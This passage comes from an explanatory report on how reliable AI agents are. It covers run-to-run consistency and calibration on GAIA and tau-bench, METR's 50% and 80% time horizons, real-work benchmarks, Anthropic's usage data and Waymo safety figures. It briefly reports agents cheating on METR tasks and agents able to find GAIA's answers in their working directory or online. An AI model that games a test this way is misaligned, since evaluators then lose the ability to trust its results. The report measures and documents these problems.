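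Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, has an outcome consistency of 0.84 on GAIA, the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash and far above GPT-5.5's 0.60. Most of Haiku's consistency comes from failing the same tasks on every run. Low accuracy helps explain the paper's finding that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, but it can't be the whole explanation. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 0.73 for consistency on GAIA, with accuracies of 46.7% and 52.5%, near the middle of the scale, where consistency is hardest to achieve. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that larger models vary more between runs because they know more ways to solve a problem.

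Agents also tend to choose the same kinds of action each time but take them in a different order. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for choosing similar actions and 0.53 for taking them in a similar order. It scored 0.61 for steady use of resources, which means that its use of resources such as time and computing typically varied by about half of the average. An auditor or a finance department may care about these variations even when every answer is right. For open-ended creative work, where variety is useful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving the consistency of actions out of the score.

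### Paraphrases, faults and confidence

Most models coped well with injected faults and changed formats. This may be partly because the fault test was mild, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only a few of the changes that real systems go through. Rewording the task lowered accuracy more, especially on GAIA, where Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 69% of its normal accuracy, falling from 46.7% to about 32%. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 88%. On tau-bench, both GPT-5.5 and Claude 3 Haiku had perfect scores for paraphrases, but such a score is of little use to a customer if the agent usually fails. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page shows that the model succeeded in only 20.5% of its normal runs.

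Newer models are better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate on average. On tau-bench, however, nearly all models were severely overconfident, though newer Claude models did modestly better. When Rabanser and colleagues kept only the tasks on which the agent was most confident, most models' accuracy hardly improved. For those agents, a stricter confidence threshold would mainly reduce the number of tasks completed.

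Telling successes from failures is a separate ability, and it has not improved as steadily. The study measures it by how often an agent is more confident about a success than about a failure, where 0.5 is chance. GPT-5.5 scored 0.72 on tau-bench, up from 0.57 for GPT-5.2. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.77, but the much more accurate Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.57, so the newer agent's confidence gives a user less help in finding its failures.

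The combined Brier score does not show this weakness. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both score 0.80 for predictability. GPT-5.5's score reflects informative confidence ratings, which score 0.76 for distinguishing its successes from its failures, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's score comes mostly from its accuracy. An agent that claimed 100% confidence in every answer would have a Brier score equal to its accuracy, which is 0.79 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. If Gemini 3.5 Flash had stated 79% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.84, higher than the 0.80 it got with its actual ratings.

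### Which agents change places

Averaged over both benchmarks, the rankings by accuracy and by reliability differ, though not dramatically:

| Agent | Accuracy | Accuracy rank | Reliability | Reliability rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.0% | 1 | 0.85 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 2 | 0.84 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.1% | 5 | 0.84 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.2% | 7 | 0.80 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.8% | 8 | 0.73 | 13 |
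| Claude 3 Haiku | 16.7% | 15 | 0.69 | 15 |

The most reliable agent, with a score of 0.87, ranks only fourth for accuracy, at 74.6%. It is almost certainly Claude Opus 4.5, because its calibration on GAIA is exceptional and Rabanser and colleagues single out that model for this quality.

The rankings of all 15 agents by accuracy and by reliability have a correlation of about 0.88, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would usually pick one of the more reliable agents. The reliability score is more useful when agents are close in accuracy. For example, four agents had accuracies between 46.7% and 52.8%. Their reliability ranged from 0.73 to 0.80, and the most accurate, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was the least reliable.

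Small gaps in the rankings shouldn't count for much. On tau-bench alone, GPT-5.5 has lower accuracy than Gemini 3.1 Pro (79.5% vs. 82.1%) but higher reliability (0.89 vs. 0.86). The accuracy gap amounts to two successes in 78 runs, and a repeat of the experiment could easily remove it.

### Whether capable agents become reliable anyway

A sceptic could argue that reliability doesn't need to be measured separately because it will follow if capability keeps improving. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it can state 100% confidence every time and be right.

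In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues accept this argument for perfect agents but reject it for present ones. They compare it to saying that a perfectly accurate classifier is also perfectly fair, which is true but doesn't help anyone judge existing classifiers. Two agents with the same accuracy can still fail in different ways, and failures that always fall on the same tasks are easier to fix or block. An agent can also do well on a benchmark but fail when users phrase things differently. Rabanser and colleagues expect agents to keep scoring below perfect, because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as agents improve.

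The objection is stronger than the reply suggests, because accuracy limits how inconsistent an agent can be even when accuracy is well below 100%. With a mean success rate of 50%, outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0 to 1. At 90% it can't fall below 0.64, and at 99% it can't fall below 0.96. The Brier score also tends to rise with accuracy, as the Gemini example shows. The metrics are therefore less independent of capability than the paper's description suggests, and some of the correlation between the two rankings follows from how the metrics are defined.

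But the reply is right about the agents in the study. Even the most accurate succeeded only 80% of the time, so the agents could fail in very different patterns, and the four with accuracies near 50% did. These differences matter most when nobody reviews the agent's work before it takes effect.

### Limits of the evidence

The study covers two benchmarks, which Rabanser and colleagues describe as a narrow slice of what agents do, and the tau-bench results come from only 26 tasks. The study used one scaffold for each benchmark. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, discussed earlier, found that run-to-run consistency varied widely between agent configurations, so another scaffold could change the reliability scores and perhaps the ranking. Setting the temperature to zero probably made some agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that maximise their accuracy. The safety results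 rely on the judgement of GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

GAIA also needed repairs. During an audit, Princeton found that agents could find the correct answers in a file in their working directory or in copies of the benchmark on the web. Another fault made agents fail every task that involved a spreadsheet. The conference version uses the repaired setup.

That version also adds GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all released after the first round of tests, which allows a limited check of the original finding. All four were much more accurate than earlier models, but their reliability did not improve at nearly the same rate, and on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor. The same team used the same two benchmarks, so the results don't establish whether the gap exists in other kinds of work. The version also stops at May 2026,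 so it leaves out later models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) proposes measuring an agent's success while varying the number of repeated runs, the amount of change to the task, and the rate of infrastructure failures. This design could show how problems combine, whereas the Princeton study changed the wording, the tools and the data formats separately. For example, a customer may phrase a request oddly while the booking system is timing out, and an agent that copes with either problem alone may not cope with both.

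## Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

The evaluator METR runs each task several times and measures its difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that it will succeed at a given rate. METR publishes one horizon for 50% success and another for 80%, so its data can show whether agents rank differently, or progress slows, when users need more reliable work. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a skilled person two hours, not to how long the agent works. Agents that succeed usually finish several times faster than a person would.

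### From task results to a horizon

In January 2026, METR replaced its set of 170 tasks with a set of 228, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1*. Most come from software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result.

METR first estimates how long each task takes a person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours. For the 29% of tasks with no usable times, METR relied on an expert's estimate.

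Each agent then attempts every task, usually six or eight times. METR also checks the runs for cheating, which can change a horizon by more than a factor of ten. It then fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success on a task of length t:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The curve has two fitted numbers for each model. The 50% horizon is h, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate p:

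horizon at p = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 50% success the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is h. At 80% the bracket equals 1/4, so an agent's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon if β = 1 and a sixteenth if β = 0.5.

METR computes confidence intervals by repeating the fit on random resamples of the tasks and runs. It resamples whole families of similar tasks first, because a model that succeeds at one task in a family often succeeds at the others.

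### Two models that change places

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file, lists these horizons for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, both released in February 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 hours | 70 minutes | 27 to 170 minutes |
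| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 3.9 to 11.6 hours | 90 minutes | 52 to 159 minutes |

*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (Barry, 2026), METR's analysis of its modelling, gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and implies an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

Opus 4.6 leads by almost two to one at 50% success but trails at 80%. The figures imply a β of about 0.59 for Opus 4.6 and 0.96 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so success falls more gradually for Opus 4.6 as tasks get longer. Putting these values into the formula gives horizons at other success rates:

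| Success rate | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.0 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 73% | 2.3 hours | 2.3 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 99% | 19 seconds | 3 minutes |

Opus 4.6 has the longer time horizon at success rates below about 73%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has the longer one above that. On an eight-hour task, the curves predict success 56% of the time for Opus 4.6 and 45% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a half-hour task, they predict 87% for Opus 4.6 and 92% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

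The confidence intervals are too wide to establish that this reversal is real. At 80% success, the gap is only 20 minutes, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's whole interval lies inside that of Opus 4.6. The intervals at 50% also overlap. Comparing two models directly is somewhat more precise than comparing their separate intervals, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Kwa (2026), in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, makes this point but still sees little reason to care whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

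The reversal is also doubtful because it depends entirely on giving each model its own slope, β. Barry fitted another version in which every model has the same β. Curves with the same β never cross, so the agent with the longer 50% horizon has the longer horizon at every success rate. When Barry hid one family of tasks at a time and predicted its results from the rest, this version did better than METR's usual curve and every other alternative tested. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, repeated the comparison and found that the shared slope did better on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. Separate slopes seem to add more noise than information with this many tasks. The reversal illustrates well how a ranking can change with the success rate, but it is only weak evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro is the more dependable of the two.

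### What a 50% horizon means for a single task

A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean that an agent always completes half of them, or that it completes each one half the time. METR says actual performance falls between the two, and gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it then estimated at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

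GPT-5's breadth on these tasks was about two thirds if a task counts after one success and one third if every run must succeed. But six successful runs don't show that an agent will always succeed at a task.

Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across all 228 tasks and 26 models in the data set. If a task's length determined an agent's success rate and the runs were independent, all runs of a task should agree about 60% of the time, but they agreed 83% of the time. Tasks of equal length therefore differ a good deal in difficulty for a particular agent, and much of the apparent chance in the curve comes from fixed differences between tasks.

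An 80% horizon is an average over tasks of similar length, so it doesn't show how reliable an agent is on each task. Suppose a manager gives ten one-hour jobs to an agent with an 80% horizon of one hour. The agent might complete eight of them every time and the other two never, or it might fail at each job one time in five. The horizon is the same in both cases, but the first is easier to supervise because the failures are consistent. Only the repeated runs behind the horizon show which case applies.

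### Why METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon

Kwa points out that some jobs need a success rate of 98% or more before automating them is worthwhile, particularly when mistakes are costly and hard to spot. The formula can produce a horizon at any success rate, but at 99% the result depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. It gives 19 seconds for Opus 4.6, while the constant risk of failure per minute described earlier gives about ten minutes for an agent with the same 50% horizon. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both kinds of curve to results on a set of mathematics problems, and the two agreed closely on how models ranked. That agreement is in the middle of the range, so it does little to show which curve is more accurate at 99%.

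The curve has only two fitted numbers, so results on short tasks also affect its estimates for long tasks, and vice versa. Barry showed this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded in every run of every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered record was strictly better than the real one, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

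The cause is the way METR's method treats failures on easy tasks. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, and a failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% counts ten times as much against the fit as a failure on a task predicted at 50%. A shallower curve reduces this penalty, so the fitted curve becomes shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. An agent that occasionally fails trivial tasks can therefore appear better at very long ones. The effect on the 50% horizon was large only for Opus 4.6, probably because its horizon was so close to the upper end of the task lengths, where there were few tasks to constrain the curve.

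Barry tried about ten other ways of fitting the data, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Moss (2026) argues in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude, an error much larger than the change from any of Barry's alternatives.

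Kwa estimates that directly measuring a time horizon at 99% success would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, which is more than METR has in total. An agent that fails 1% of the time would still complete 300 tasks without a failure about 5% of the time, so even a perfect record on 300 tasks would barely support a claim of 99% reliability. The tasks would also have to be very short, which METR says makes them harder to design and time.

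Faulty tasks would be a bigger problem. If 2% of the tasks in a band are impossible because of a mistake in the instructions or the scoring, a perfect agent succeeds 98% of the time and its 99% horizon is zero. Such errors affected almost half of tau-bench's airline tasks, so keeping the error rate below 1% would take unusual care.

METR expects the true horizon at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends are similar. That is a reasonable guess about the rate of growth, but it doesn't show which jobs an agent can do now with one failure in a hundred.

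### How far the choice of tasks moves the estimates

Barry thinks the set of tasks matters more than the curve. When METR changed from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the horizon of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes these changes mainly to the new tasks and to random noise. Because horizons rose for newer models and fell for older ones, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

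A few tasks can have a large effect on horizon estimates near the top of the range. Removing the public tasks, which make up about 15% of METR's total, lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, whereas most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%. Barry traced almost all of the difference to a few machine learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the model is simply good at this type of work. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50% horizon stayed the same on the private tasks alone, Opus 4.6 would lead it by less than an hour.

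The lengths of the longest tasks are also the least certain. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times, and the rest have estimates. Barry reckons that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are likely to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To gauge the size of this bias, Barry added more noise to the task lengths, observed how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to lengths without noise. This correction shortened the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40% and, with METR's usual curve, lengthened its 80% horizon by about 9%. Barry stresses how uncertain the correction is. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, likewise advises against taking the 12-hour figure literally.

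Errors in human times matter less for the rate of progress. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results. The confidence intervals of the horizons widened by 14%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, for old and new models alike, so the slope of the trend would stay the same.

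METR's human times also leave out failed attempts, although someone giving up after six hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. Including these attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47% in the same analysis. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, because it would then have underestimated the length of those tasks in particular. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

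### Whether equal jumps mean equal progress

METR's curve assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time its human length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by letting the amount vary with task length, in the same way for every model. They found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and look the same on METR's chart.

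The reanalysis's fits predicted held-out results better than the straight-line fit on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The fits are nearly the same for the strongest models, so the reanalysis changes the earlier part of the trend more than its latest points.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability on these tasks without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR's chart therefore appears to be a good record of growing ability at software tasks, even where the hours on its axis are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the straight line to continue for longer tasks, since difficulty could flatten or steepen again beyond a day of work. Moss similarly found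 that four models of progress fit the existing data equally well but give very different forecasts.

### Horizons for other kinds of work

A horizon measured on software tasks is a poor guide to horizons for other work. METR applied its method to other fields in 2025 and found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, while horizons for visual computer use, where an agent has to read a screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa attributes this to weaknesses such as poor perception. At the same ratio, a 12-hour software horizon would correspond to a visual horizon of about 7 to 18 minutes, though perception may have improved since. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

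Requiring 80% success instead of 50% shortens a model's time horizon by a factor of about four to ten, and switching from software tasks to screen work shortened it by considerably more. For a buyer with mixed office work, the range of tasks used to measure a horizon may therefore matter more than whether the developer quotes the 50% or the 80% figure.

In some fields, the time a task takes a human is a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI. METR found a low correlation between human time and AI success on tests of video understanding. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, which ought to reflect the hours involved, did not correlate with a model's success rate. Kwa admits not knowing why. A time horizon means little in such cases, because there is no typical task length at which an agent starts to fail.

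Conditions also differ within software. METR's human testers come to each task with little background, as a new employee or freelancer would, and an engineer who already knows the code would be faster. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their results fall substantially when people judge the whole work instead of running automatic tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style projections with figures from OpenAI's and Google's own work and finds the projected 80% horizons 33 and 41 times too long. Those projections convert scores on another index into METR's units, so the comparison tests the conversion as well as the horizons.

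### Longer tasks and tests of judgment

By spring 2026, the strongest models were reaching the limit of what METR's task set could measure. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of about 17.4 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55.1 hours, and METR regards any figure above 16 hours as unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence on the capabilities relevant to speeding up AI research. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review.

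Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgment than on coding. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance. These tests cover only a small part of what people mean by judgment, and a design that METR's specialists would use is a high standard. Even so, the results fit Kwa's concern, raised in January, that a benchmark made only of tasks a program can grade is likely to overstate how well an agent does at other work, because developers can train models on any such task.

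### Whether the 50% and 80% trends run in parallel

When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the trend at 80% success resembled the trend at 50%, with horizons about five times shorter. If agents had since become more capable without becoming more dependable, the ratio between the two horizons should have grown. The figures that Metavert lists for recent models give these ratios:

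| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

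The ratios stay close to the original five, except for Opus 4.6, whose slope is very sensitive to failures on short tasks. The two trends were therefore still roughly parallel in spring 2026. These models all predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, so the table doesn't show whether the pattern has continued.

On METR's tasks, agents reached 80% success on jobs of a given length about a year after they reached 50%. Because the ratio between the two horizons is constant, the 80% horizon trails the 50% horizon by a constant time. At a doubling time of 131 days, a horizon takes about 11 months to grow by a factor of 5.6. This is consistent with the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which at 3.1 hours lies between the 50% horizons of o3 (April 2025) and GPT-5 (August 2025), 8 to 12 months earlier.

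The parallel is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR calculates both horizons from the same two-parameter curve. Kwa says the horizons are not fully independent and calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought". The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes could also widen the gap between a model's two horizons when they lie on either side of it, even if the model's reliability has not changed.

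The parallel trends and the Princeton finding that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy can both hold, because they rest on different measures. The Princeton scores have a ceiling and include how well an agent's confidence matches its results, while a horizon can grow without limit as agents become able to complete longer tasks. METR's 80% horizon also averages over many different tasks, so it can keep doubling even if agents remain erratic on some of them.

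## Evidence from paid work and deployed systems

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can grade them. Paid work has to satisfy a client or employer, who may reject a result that would pass an automatic test, so samples of real jobs are better evidence of how broad an agent's useful abilities are. The best evidence of reliability comes from systems in daily use, above all robotaxis, because they repeat one job often enough for rare failures to appear.

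### Freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested agents on whole projects that professionals had already done, such as product designs, videos and architectural plans. They started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. They dropped those that need physical labour, such as local photography, and those whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. That left 43 categories. They then bought samples of past work from freelancers, added some projects from elsewhere, and removed any that needed contact with a client or couldn't be shown to evaluators. The final set has 240 projects in 23 categories.

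Each project consists of a brief, input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the averages were 28.9 hours and $633. Three people compare the agent's work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the majority considers the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

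The best rate has risen quickly:

| Date | Agent or model | Automation rate | Equivalent number of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 of 240 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 of 240 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 of 240 |

The latest figure comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which gives 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

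Better scaffolding accounts for part of the rise. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an agent working on a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and, when needed, a powerful graphics processor. A second agent reviewed each result as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the second approved it or the project's budget ran out, at $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 on every project, each accepted project would have cost about $950, more than the average professional's price. Actual spending was probably lower, since the Center for AI Safety set the cap so that few projects would reach it.

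Systems score differently when measured by money earned instead of projects completed. In the 2025 results, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the total price, because the projects it completed were cheaper than average. GPT-5 completed fewer projects than Grok 4 but earned more ($1,180 compared with $858).

Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but agreement was easy to reach when almost every project failed. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of the projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The low scores are still believable because the typical failures were obvious. Agents delivered corrupt or empty files, and one video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Judging should become harder now that the best agent completes two projects in five, and Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall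 as the work became more complex.

The automation rate measures breadth, but one scored attempt per project can't show reliability. As with time horizons, the same 41.3% could come from an agent that always succeeds on 99 projects and always fails on the rest, or from one that has a 41.3% chance of success on every project. Averaged over projects, the chance of two successes in a row would be 41% for the first agent and 17% for the second, which matters to a client who needs a new floor plan every week.

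Time horizons suit some work better than others. On these projects, an agent's success rate doesn't fall as the time a professional needs rises. Models can finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours, yet fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. The Center for AI Safety therefore doesn't use a time horizon to summarise performance.

### Tasks from 44 occupations

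*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI introduced around the same time, also starts from real work but gave a very different impression of how much AI could do. It covers nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US economic output and, within each sector, the occupations with the highest total pay among those in which at least 60% of the work is digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average.

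For the published results, other experts in the same occupation compared model and human work on 220 of the tasks without being told which was which, and each comparison took more than an hour. They rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human expert's 47.6% of the time. Newer models have since overtaken every model in that comparison, so the figure is a 2025 baseline and a poor guide to what current models can do.

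This score is close to 50%, but parity with the experts would be slightly above that because a tie counts in the model's favour. Two equally good experts who tied 10% of the time would each win or tie 55% of the time. Work that loses to an expert's can still be useful, and a client with no expert version to compare it with might have been happy with it.

Two benchmarks of paid work produced very different top scores in the same season, 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index and 47.6% on GDPval. The gap comes largely from differences in the tasks and how they are judged. GDPval's instructions supply all the necessary context, and its tasks mostly involve documents and similar office files, while the Remote Labor Index includes much animation, audio and 3D design. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less context, so a manager who must first work out what a client wants can expect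 results below the GDPval score.

Instructions and scaffolding also affect performance. GPT-5 originally looked at images of its finished files in 15% of cases. When Patwardhan and colleagues told it to check its work and gave it some further help, that rose to 97%, and its win rate rose by about five percentage points. The share of its slide decks with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. Some of the original failures therefore resulted from a lack of checking, which a developer could reduce without training a new model.

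GDPval contains more information about reliability than its main score shows. Patwardhan and colleagues sampled each model three times per task and had three experts grade each sample, but the main score averages the results. With a mean of 47.6%, the chance of three acceptable results in a row could be anywhere from 11% to 47.6%. Publishing the results by task would narrow that range, but any two experts agreed only 71% of the time, so mixed results on a task could come from the graders as well as the model.

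### Partial credit and an employer's standard

Testers can also use tasks from their own organisation, where colleagues know what a good result looks like. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did this with jobs such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% on a scoring rubric.

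But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the newest, met Epoch's standard for an employee. Work can score 65% on the rubric by getting most points right and still need someone to redo an essential part. The employee standard is therefore more useful to a manager deciding whether to delegate a job completely, while the rubric is better for tracking progress before any model meets that standard. The tasks came from one small organisation, so the result is better evidence about research work than about the economy.

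The scoring method can change which model leads, even on a single benchmark. On AA-Briefcase, the simulated business projects described earlier, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 66.1% on the rubric and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61.2%. In head-to-head comparisons of the finished work, Anthropic lists Opus 5.5 ahead, with a rating of 1800 to 1785. The gap in ratings is small, but it is a reason not to choose an agent for office work by rubric score alone.

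### What people use Claude for

Anthropic's Economic Index measures which tasks people bring to Claude, whereas benchmarks measure what agents can do on assigned tasks. The Index matches conversations to the tasks that make up each occupation. In data from January 2025, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 36% of jobs. Combining data from later reports raised this to 49%, according to Anthropic's *Economic Research*. Some of the increase may come from the larger number of conversations, which makes a rare task more likely to appear at least once.

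The 49% figure measures attempted breadth. A job can count towards it even if Claude usually fails at the tasks or the tasks fill only a few minutes of the working week. In January 2026, Anthropic added a measure that weights each task by Claude's success rate and by the task's importance in the job, which depends on how often workers do it and how long it takes.

Weighting tasks by time and success rate can change which of two jobs looks more exposed. Suppose a clerk and a teacher each have ten tasks. People use Claude for two of the clerk's tasks, which fill 70% of the clerk's time, and Claude succeeds at them 90% of the time, so the weighted share is 63%. People use Claude for six of the teacher's tasks, which fill 40% of the teacher's time, and Claude succeeds at them 60% of the time, so the weighted share is 24%. By the number of tasks alone, the teacher's job looks three times as exposed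 as the clerk's.

Anthropic found that data entry keyers and radiologists were much more affected by AI than the unweighted measure suggested, while teachers and software developers were relatively less affected. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that counting failures also roughly halved Anthropic's forecast of how much AI would raise productivity. The analysis used a million conversations and a million transcripts from software that connects to Claude, all from November 2025.

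Claude's success rate was lower on tasks that take humans longer, which agrees with METR's results but not with those from the Remote Labor Index. The two kinds of evidence cover different work, and people may also bring Claude only the long tasks they expect it to manage. A more basic weakness of transcripts as evidence of success is that a user can end a conversation satisfied and discover the mistake a week later.

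Anthropic (2026) has since added a survey of users, launched in April. Respondents said AI could do a larger share of their work than the usage data for their occupations suggested. They may know about uses that never appear in Anthropic's data, such as work with other companies' models. They may also be counting tasks that AI can do occasionally but not dependably, which an employer would not count.

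### Robotaxis and driver assistance

Robotaxis are a clear example of a narrow and highly reliable system. They operate without a human driver, but only within a set domain, such as particular streets in particular cities. Driver assistance can steer and brake on almost any road, but a person has to watch and take over when it makes a mistake. Robotaxis need to be much more reliable because no one is at the wheel to correct them.

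Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The approximate counts, calculated from the published differences and percentages, are:

| Crash outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
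|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Because there were only three of the most serious crashes, chance has a large effect on the percentage. The true average for that distance could plausibly be as high as nine, which would still be about 85% below the human figure. Waymo doesn't yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically reliable one.

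The comparison depends on how Waymo estimates the human figures. It uses police records and mileage data for passenger vehicles on the kinds of road where its cars operate, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. This adjustment matters because human injury-crash rates range from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's own rates in those cities are 0.56 and 0.67.

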